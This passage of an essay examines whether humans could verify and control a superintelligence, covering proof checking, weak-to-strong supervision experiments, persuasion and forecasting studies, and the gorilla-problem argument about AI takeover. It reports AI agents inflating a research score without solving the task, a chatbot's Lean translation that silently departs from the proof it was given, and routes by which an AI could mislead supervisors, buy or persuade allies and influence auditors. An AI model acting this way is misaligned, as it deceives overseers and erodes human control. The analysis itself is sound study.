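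In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a method for checking a matrix product in only about *n*² steps. Suppose someone claims that A times B equals C. The checker picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies B by the list and A by the result, and compares this with C times the list. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer passes twenty rounds less than once in a million. With 10,000 rows, *n*^2.25 is a billion and *n*² is a hundred million. This tenfold saving is modest, but it grows with the size of the matrices.

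A checker can test a claim even without the ability needed to see that it is true. For example, a color-blind man may have two balls that look the same to him, and a friend who says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he did. If the balls were the same color, she would have to guess, and she would be right twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts. So if she does get twenty right in a row, he can be almost certain that the colors differ, though he still can't see the difference. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that a checker with modest computing power can use this kind of questioning to test a very wide range of claims by someone with unlimited power, including claims about who wins a game too complicated for the checker to analyze.

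A dog could not use any of these methods because it could not understand the claim or know which result would refute it. If language is what lets humans use them, humans would keep that ability when checking a superintelligence.

Checking has limits even in mathematics. Suppose someone wants to divide a school into two teams so that as many friendships as possible run between the teams. Anyone can count the friendships that cross a proposed division, but knowing whether another division would do better is much harder. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible total. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that guaranteeing anything more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose answers are quick to check. Similarly, people who ask a superintelligence for a plan may be able to confirm that the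 plan meets their conditions without knowing whether the superintelligence knew of a better one.

### What a proof checker establishes

Journal proofs omit steps that a trained reader can fill in, and long ones exhaust their readers. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking spheres is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and would say only that they were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then organized a project to have a computer check every step, which took until 2014.

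Mathematicians now mostly do this in Lean, a programming language. A person or an AI writes both the theorem and its proof as code. One large part of Lean breaks the code into tiny logical steps. A much smaller part, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without knowing how to run the company.

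The largest test so far came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to check by eye. The organizations that maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

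Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had recently listed four questions to ask about any such proof: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Programs can do most of the checking for the last three, but a person has to judge whether the statement is right, because that depends on what mathematicians mean by the theorem. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the definition fits on one line and was already in Mathlib.

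Checking the result was harder for Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved that the theory exists, meaning that it has a sound mathematical foundation. After a committee of physicists released the Lean code, Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code established only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly rules out as a solution. Woit could be right even if every line of the code is correct.

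Lean also doesn't check an article that accompanies the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while the original equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot instead used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

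They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. The article bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The Lean code uses five, so it proves a weaker bound, and it does so by a different method. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code solves the Navier–Stokes problem. The theorem is therefore secure, but a mathematician who wants to use an intermediate result from the article has to check it separately.

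Small slips can do more damage where there is no Lean proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. It withdrew three the next day because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Mowshowitz notes that these three had no Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

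### Correct but not understood

A person can check a result without understanding it, as the color-blind man does. The child in Edward's example cannot follow why a chess player resigned, but could check the decision by playing on from the same position against a strong opponent, trying every defense and losing each time.

Both kinds of work followed the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture is about maps that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. According to the conjecture, if such a map meets a condition that makes it reversible near every point, it is reversible everywhere. Alpöge announced a counterexample that he credited largely to Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. It sends three different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0),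 so the input can't be recovered from the output.

A patient student can check this. For inputs *x*, *y* and *z*, the last of the map's three formulas is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*. At (1, −3/2, 13/2) it gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as claimed. The other two formulas are longer but no more advanced, and another short calculation confirms that the map is reversible near every point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map in Isabelle, a different proof checker, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

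The mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new, the next day. He calls the verification extremely quick, but writes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. The condition on reversibility requires 1,329 coefficients to equal zero at once, far more than the number of adjustable coefficients.

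Tao then explains the map with as few such miracles as possible. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors have the same product. But a slight change to a pair moves its roots only slightly, so if the linear factor's root is distinct from the other two and the scale of the factors is fixed, no nearby pair has the same product. Multiplication is then reversible near every such pair but not overall, which is what a counterexample needs. The last step is choosing a set of pairs that has the same form as ordinary three-dimensional space. One kind of choice works, and Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

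Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the AI gave no explanation with its answer. They show why certain terms appear in the formulas but call the choice of coefficients an open problem. People checked the map within a day and understood much of it, though not all, by the following day, whereas a dog can't check a human's proof or understand much of it.

The Riemann proof was much harder to understand. Alpöge said he was presenting it before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics. He said his attempt at a readable version had passed 250,000 pages and called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", though he later said the page count was a joke. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, objected that mathematics is about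 the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it. Within weeks other people had cut the proof from 17 million lines to 300,000 and then to 76,000, and according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* leading mathematicians were beginning to understand the argument.

Experts can often tell more about such a proof than whether it is correct. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked toward the Unique Games Conjecture for many years without proving it. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, her husband and a fellow complexity theorist, reported her comment that OpenAI's proof introduces a completely new construction. Recognizing what is new in a proof takes a great deal of understanding, though less than inventing it.

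STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors for a proof and for evidence that they understand it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the area, and that people who do this probably couldn't answer questions about their own work. For the 2027 conference, each person may be an author on at most five papers, and each paper needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains it. The *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

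The rules also respond to a shortage of people to check results. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 or more for 2027. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that Buzzard looked through thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own area and told *New Scientist* that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof. Even if checking a result takes a hundredth of the work of finding it, an AI that produces results a thousand times faster than people do will leave most of them unchecked unless machines check them too.

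### Tasks without an answer key

Lean can check a proof because the axioms and rules are fixed in advance. Most of what people would want from a superintelligence has no such rules to check it against. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

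Those reviewers could tell that the papers were poor without an answer key. This is weak evidence about superintelligence because the papers were below the reviewers' own standard. An experienced editor can spot a bad novel in a few pages, but editors have also rejected books that later generations considered masterpieces. If a machine's research were better than the reviewers' own, they might reject it for departing from what they know, or accept a bad paper because it resembled a good one.

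Some answers can be checked only after a long delay. Kapoor and colleagues consider the objection that AI may speed up drug discovery without speeding up cures, because clinical trials take years. They accept that trials are a bottleneck and want researchers to look for ways to speed them up. Theories can take even longer to check. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Patel notes that Copernicus's model, in which the planets move in circles around the sun, was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centered one. An astronomer in 1550 who judged the two models by their predictions would have chosen the wrong one. A superintelligence could likewise propose a correct idea that did worse than a wrong one on every test available at the time.

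The comparison with dogs holds up fairly well here. A dog feels a vaccine injection at once, but it experiences the benefit, if at all, only as the absence of a disease. If it could choose, it would presumably refuse every vaccination. People who judged a superintelligence's plans by their first results might also reject good plans, or approve bad ones that started well.

Other tasks are hard to check because people cannot say exactly what they want. Suppose a city asks a superintelligence to redesign its schools. Test scores would be available within a few years, but parents also want their children to be happy, keep their friends and grow into decent adults, and they disagree about how much each matters. If the city judged the plan by test scores alone, it would not be checking for everything it wanted. As with the Riemann hypothesis, the city has to state correctly what is to be checked,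 but it has no one-line definition to rely on.

The city could still check parts of the plan. Accountants could confirm that the budget adds up, and engineers could confirm that the buildings are safe. A trial in three schools would reveal some mistakes before they spread to the others. These checks wouldn't show whether the whole plan was good, but they would rule out many bad ones. A dog can't check its owner's plans in any comparable way.

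### Small models as supervisors

If people cannot check a system's answers, they might still guide it by training it on their own best judgments, in the hope that its judgment becomes better than theirs. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by having a small language model supervise a larger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a superhuman model. This is also a proportional analogy, but researchers can build and measure the pair of language models, and the stronger party in that pair is an AI.

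The researchers trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, including some that it got wrong. They trained the large model on those labels alone. They also trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done, and used this ceiling to calculate the share of the performance gap that the large model had recovered:

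share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. The share rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to give GPT-4 some credit for being confident in its own answer, even when it disagreed with the supervisor's label. On chess puzzles, the students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Students also did poorly at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, recovering only about 10% of the gap with ordinary training. Of the three kinds of task, this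 is the closest to the value judgments that people would most want a superintelligence to get right.

A student model can outdo its supervisor because it doesn't learn the task from scratch. A large model trained on a vast amount of text can already distinguish favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones fairly well, so the labels mainly have to indicate that this is the task. If the supervisor's mistakes are scattered, the rule that best fits the labels is still the correct one. If training continues for too long, the student begins to learn the mistakes as well.

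Burns and colleagues acknowledged two important differences between their experiment and the situation it represents. First, a superhuman model may be extremely good at predicting what people would say, so it could easily imitate human errors and might learn to reproduce them rather than correct them. In the experiment, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, but those errors came from small models and may be harder to imitate. Second, the large models had been trained on a great deal of human writing about tasks like the ones in the experiment. A superhuman model's most important abilities may be ones that no human has ever demonstrated, and a label may not be enough to bring them out.

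In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how often pairs of models made the same mistakes. Student models gained more from supervisors that were less like them, because each had knowledge the other lacked. The researchers also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. This is a bad sign for using one AI to supervise another. Human supervisors might have an advantage because their mistakes differ from a machine's, unless the machine learns to imitate them.

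In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Myeongho Jeon and colleagues found a more serious weakness. The basic method often left the strong model worse than its weak supervisors when the data differed from what the supervisors had learned from. They recovered much of the loss by having the strong model learn which of several supervisors to rely on. People supervising a superintelligence would face the same difficulty, because they would have to judge many situations unlike any they had experienced.

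In all of these experiments the supervisor did little more than supply labels, while people can also ask questions, demand reasons and run tests. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Hao Lang and colleagues had two copies of a strong model argue for different answers, and the weak supervisor read the arguments before labeling the examples. Its labels improved, and so did the student trained on them. The method resembles a jury hearing two expert witnesses, and it depends on false arguments being easier to expose than to defend.

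In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents look for better weak-to-strong methods (*Automated Alignment Researchers*). Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents recovered 97%. The agents' best method also recovered 94% on mathematics problems but only 47% on programming, and it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it in training one of its commercial models. Some agents also raised the score without solving the problem. One had the student ignore the supervisor and choose the most common answer to each mathematics question, because that answer was usually right.

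The agents could make such fast progress because every attempt received a score, which Anthropic could calculate because it had the correct answers. Nobody would have the correct answers for a superhuman model's hardest work, so people might not be able to tell a method that recovered 80% of the gap there from one that recovered 10%. The models in these experiments also had no apparent reason to mislead their supervisors, but a superintelligence whose aims conflict with its supervisors' aims may have one.

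## Whether greater intelligence brings power over others

A superintelligence that misled its supervisors would still need enough power to get its way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known reason to expect that it would have that power, which he called the gorilla problem. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes his account, in which the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans around ten million years ago, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans do. Russell writes that people feel queasy about making something more intelligent than themselves because they understand that their control over other species "is a result of our intelligence".

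As an argument, it runs like this:

1. Humans control the fate of gorillas.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than humans.
4. So a superintelligence would control the fate of humans.

A superintelligence would by definition be more intelligent than humans, so the argument depends on what "control" means and on whether intelligence is what gives humans control over gorillas.

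### Gorillas, rats and microbes

Humans control gorillas more thoroughly than they control some other less intelligent species. Cities have poisoned and trapped rats for centuries without eliminating them. Ants live in the walls or gardens of most homes, whether or not the owners want them there. People eradicated smallpox by 1980, but that took a worldwide vaccination campaign against a single virus, and nobody could do the same to microbes in general.

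Rats are presumably less intelligent than gorillas but harder for humans to control, so control doesn't simply increase with the gap in intelligence. Gorillas are easy to control partly because they are large, few and confined to a handful of African forests, and because a female raises only one infant every few years. Rats breed quickly, hide well and live on what people throw away. Humans breed slowly, like gorillas, but there are about eight billion of them and they live almost everywhere.

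This is some comfort about extinction but much less about control. People who fail to rid their city of rats still decide where the sewers go, and the rats have no influence on the decision. Humans could likewise survive a superintelligence in large numbers and have no say in anything important.

### What intelligence did by itself

People with brains much like today's lived for tens of thousands of years without having much power over gorillas. An unarmed hunter who met one would have been safer leaving. Humans came to control the gorillas' forests only after they had accumulated a great deal of knowledge and their populations had grown large enough to support miners, gunsmiths and loggers.

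In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman roughly estimate that since the scientific revolution, economic output has grown 10,000-fold and the distances people can measure have grown a trillion-fold, though human brains have not improved. They argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and had more to build on, not because he was more intelligent.

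They also point out that the most intelligent people are not usually in charge. In Swedish army tests, men who later became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future members of parliament about 0.7, compared with about 1 for economists and 1.2 for doctors. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors.

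These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Many doctors never wanted to run a company, and all of these groups come from the upper part of the human range. Height is similarly a poor guide to which professional basketball players score the most points, even though it matters a great deal in basketball. The importance of intelligence is clearer across species, since no gorilla has ever run a company. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, adds that powerful people use other people's intelligence by hiring them. It concludes that power requires intelligence but also other things, such as courage and goals.

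Russell's explanation of human control is true but incomplete. Intelligence made that control possible, but humans also needed knowledge, numbers, hands and a great deal of time. A superintelligence would need some equivalent of each, and it might get them much faster than humans did.

### Where extra ability helps

The power that extra intelligence brings also depends on headroom, the room for improvement above the best humans. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, compares headroom across several tasks. Computers are astronomically better than people at multiplying large numbers. They also beat the best humans at chess, but by a smaller margin, and after vast amounts of analysis they mostly choose openings that people had already played for decades. Even a genius on an assembly line can work no faster than the line moves.

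Chance limits ability in a different way. Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has probability *p* given everything that anyone could know, and a forecaster says *q*. The forecaster's expected score is

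p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Skill can reduce only the second part. If *p* is 70% and the forecaster says 60%, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would still expect to score 0.21.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "irreducible error" to mean error that skill cannot remove. They think this error is large in many of the areas where people most hope for or fear superhuman AI, and that humans are already close to the limit it sets.

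Barak and Edelman expect the limit to be tightest for long-term plans. If small errors in a forecast double every day, someone who measures the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately can forecast only about ten days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Weather behaves somewhat like this, and forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days out. If companies and countries are equally unpredictable, a superintelligence planning ten years ahead might do little better than a sensible person with a few rules of thumb.

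But an agent can control something without predicting it far in advance. A sailor cannot predict the waves a week ahead, but can still reach port by correcting course as the waves come. A superintelligence could revise its plans every few minutes, and it would benefit from noticing changes sooner and responding better, even to changes nobody could foresee.

Small advantages can also multiply, so a project may leave a lot of room for improvement even if each step leaves little. *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of a programmer who plans twice as many steps as needed and takes twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long. By the same arithmetic, someone who is 20% better at each of five levels of a project would finish it about 2.5 times as fast (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49).

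People also can't easily tell how close they are to the limit, because progress can stall well short of it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of predicting protein shapes, where accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, reached about 90%.

### Forecasting against the best humans

As a test of their view, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

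Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of the best AI forecasting programs with a team of its professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the humans did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team scored −20.03. In spring 2026, it scored −1.25 against ten professionals on 99 questions. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could easily have been luck. The individual results favored humans more clearly, with professionals taking nine of the top ten places.

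AI systems then came first, second and fifth in the summer Metaculus Cup, which ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The tournament's human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. One man in Texas built the winning program in less than 150 hours.

Another comparison uses superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Early in 2026 they led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equated to about a year of AI progress. By July, several AI systems were statistically level with them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

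Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this result. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly working alone, though they do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts. An earlier model's forecasts also correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown, which suggests it was largely copying them. The institute acknowledges that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

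These results show that AI can now match expert forecasters, but we can't tell from a tie how much better forecasts could get. Both might be near the limit of what can be forecast, or AI might be on its way to surpassing humans. The same Hindustan Times article describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, so most people are far from the limit. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI company, gives a reason to expect further gains. AI forecasters still make mistakes that look easy to fix, such as failing to read some web pages, and they can do research in half an hour that would take the writer a week.

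Planning also requires a harder kind of forecast, about what would happen if someone took a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when researchers tested it about a year earlier. In late 2026, experts thought it was still behind the best superforecasters on them. Barak and Edelman's argument is mainly about forecasts over many years, which nobody has yet been able to test for AI.

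### The dog and the bone

A superintelligence without a body could still get people to act for it. Barak and Edelman doubt that it would be much better at this than people are. They suggest that an advantage in intelligence helps little with persuasion, and give the example of trying to talk a dog into giving up a bone.

The obvious reply is that a dog is hard to argue with because it lacks the mental structure that arguments act on, so its resistance isn't evidence about the limits of persuasion. An owner can tell a dog that cooked bones splinter, but the dog has no beliefs about bones for this to change. The owner can still train it to drop a bone on command by first rewarding it for dropping things it values less. Most owners also make very little effort to persuade their dogs. They don't test a thousand ways of asking and keep the one that works best, as an advertiser might.

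People understand arguments, promises, threats and flattery, so they can be influenced in many more ways than a dog can. A superintelligence could influence humans through the same language they use to question it, and in this respect the comparison with dogs makes humans look safer than they are.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well current AI persuades people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

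| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual debater or member of the public had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Forty-three debaters came back after practicing against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, and they still lost by 4.1 points.

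As far as this experiment could detect, the AI's lead came from what this report calls speed rather than quality. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

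Most of the effect of a single conversation also wore off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. However, an AI that people talked to every day could renew its influence.

Changing someone's opinion of a policy is very different from getting a guard to open a door. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. One of the experiments came a little closer to testing this by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had chatted about something unrelated. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the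 charity for years raised about 7 pence more than that same comparison group. But 21 pence is a small amount to give to a good cause, and the experiment doesn't show whether AI could persuade people to do something that would seriously harm them.

### Giving a chess engine fewer pieces

A superintelligence would at first have far fewer resources than humanity, so it matters how far skill can make up for having less. Chess players can measure this by having the stronger player start with pieces missing. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts the best engines above 3600 on the Elo scale, more than 700 points above Carlsen's peak.

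Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match between strong players and a version of the open-source chess engine Leela that specializes in playing with a handicap. In 31 games, Leela started without a rook. The humans' average rating was 2166, and they each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 points out of 31, or 71%. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 71% is about 155 points stronger than the opposition (400 × log₁₀(0.71/0.29) ≈ 155), so Leela without a rook played like someone rated about 2321.

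Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the handicap programs, used these and other games to estimate how strong a human must be for an even match. The fast-game figures below come from the programs' results against people.

| What Leela gives up | Time for each player | Human rating for an even match |
|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | about 2400, an international master |
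| Knight | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | about 2600, a strong grandmaster |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | about 2900 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | about 2600 |

At the slower speed, an extra rook makes up for a gap of roughly 1,200 rating points, the difference between 3600 and 2400. When both sides start with all their pieces, a gap that size implies that the stronger player wins about a thousand games for each loss. The 1,200-point estimate is approximate, partly because Leela was playing quickly and running up to twelve games at once on a home computer.

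The handicap that humans need has been growing. *Intermediate Superintelligence* judged that no computer could beat the human champion after giving up its queen. That is probably still true in slow games. But Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, only drew a match of very fast games in which the chess program Leela started without its queen. He also lost slightly slower matches, 14–2 when Leela gave up a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it gave up a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public challenge in March 2026 in which Leela exchanged its queen for a knight before the first move. Several grandmasters tried to win more games than they lost, but only Jeffery Xiong did.

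Humans do much better with more time. Kaufman estimates that slowing a chess game from three minutes to ninety gives a strong player with an extra rook the equivalent of about 600 rating points. The debaters likewise did as well as the AI once the researchers slowed it down. If people could make a superintelligence wait for them, they would remove much of its advantage, but only the part that comes from speed.

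Leela wins by keeping the game complicated until the human makes a mistake. In Jerusalem, every human winner simplified the position into an endgame where the extra material decided the result, and all of them played with at least 97% accuracy. A side with more resources can lose its advantage through a few errors, and a stronger mind can make those errors more likely.

Chess differs from the world in ways that matter for both sides. Its rules allow only a few moves at a time, both players can see the whole board, and a program can play the same position over and over. Leela's handicap programs had played more than a million games against people by December 2025. A superintelligence could not practice taking power a million times and keep what it learned. People could also try to switch it off, get help from other countries or change the rules partway through, which chess players can't do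 against an engine.

On the other hand, a superintelligence could gain its opponents' resources by paying people, persuading them or offering them something else they want, whereas chess pieces never change sides. It could earn money honestly for years before anyone thought of it as an opponent. People might also not notice that a contest over control had begun, whereas chess players know when a match starts.

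### Makers and their machines

Gorillas and dogs had no part in designing or training humans, but humans will build a superintelligence, or the machines that build it. They decide what to train it on, can test copies of it before they release it, and supply its chips and electricity. They can also prepare for it with the help of other AI, whereas gorillas had no humans under their control to help them against the rest. Barak and Edelman think the right comparison is between a superintelligence pursuing long-term goals and humans who have powerful AI tools for short-term tasks such as designing bridges or securing computers.

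These are large advantages, and animals have nothing like them over humans. They weaken Russell's argument most while people can still stop the machine without serious harm to themselves. But the machine's dependence on people doesn't guarantee that they control it. Kings depended on peasants for food, yet peasants seldom ruled, because a peasant who stopped farming would starve before the king did. If hospitals, banks and water companies came to rely on a superintelligence, switching it off could hurt people more than it hurt the machine. It might also come to run the power stations and chip factories, and then it would no longer depend on its makers.

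A superintelligence would also have advantages that early humans lacked. Because developers can train it on human writing and copy it, it would not need tens of thousands of years to accumulate knowledge or build a population. *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that a human team often has to wait for the one member who understands some part of the project, while a team of AIs could copy that member as many times as it needed. The copies would not get tired or fall ill.

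The things that made human power slow to arrive would slow a superintelligence much less. It would still need machines or willing people to do physical work, and computers to run its copies. People own all the computers at the start, so the number of copies can grow only as fast as they allow, unless the AI can steal or buy the use of more.

### Whether institutions would hold

Narayanan and Kapoor think the gorilla problem focuses on intelligence when it should focus on power, the ability to change one's environment. They argue that humans have gained power through technology, not through better brains. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They describe a future in which people and organizations stay in control of AI much more advanced than today's, and a growing share of human work consists of controlling it.

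They also expect the change to take decades, because organizations have to rearrange how they work before a new technology makes much difference. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. An AI might be able to run a hospital long before any hospital allows it to. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of Kapoor's view, even a capable system has power in the real world only through human and institutional choices.

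*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that slow adoption reflects how institutions behave and is little evidence of what the technology will eventually do. It also calls the comparison with AI-assisted humans true by construction, since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the human's team. Chess shows why the comparison may offer little comfort. For years after Deep Blue's victory, a human and a computer working together could beat a computer alone, but by about 2013, according to the essay, the human partner had become useless. The team could match the engine only if the human played whatever the engine recommended.

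Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess and attribute it to speed. They expect people to keep contributing where outcomes are mostly unpredictable and humans are already near the limit. Barak and Edelman make a similar prediction about two imagined companies, one staffed entirely by AI and the other led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They expect the human-led company to keep up because they think extra intelligence helps much more with engineering than with strategy. They wrote in 2022, when training by trial and error had achieved little outside games. Such training has since produced programs that win mathematics and programming contests, but computers can score those contests as they can games, so the prediction about long-term strategy remains unsettled.

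If they are wrong about strategy, competition will work against human control. Suppose one company requires managers to approve every decision an AI makes, while its rival lets an AI decide immediately. If the managers almost never improve on the AI's decisions, the approvals only add delay and expense, and the slower company loses customers until it drops the approvals or fails. Armies might face stronger pressure of the same kind.

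Institutions can resist pressure of this kind. Drug companies could save a lot of money by skipping clinical trials, but the law requires all of them to run trials, and regulators check that they do. A rule that people must approve an AI's important decisions could work the same way if it applied to everyone and somebody enforced it. This is harder between countries, which have no common regulator. The people who enforce the rule can also be persuaded, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong aims could try to influence the people who audit it.

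Humans took forests from gorillas, but people might give a superintelligence power voluntarily. They might let it control a power grid because it prevents blackouts, and later a central bank because it forecasts inflation better than economists do. After twenty years, the engineers who knew how to run the grid by hand would have retired, and people might no longer be able to manage without the superintelligence.

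## What human treatment of animals says about treatment of humans

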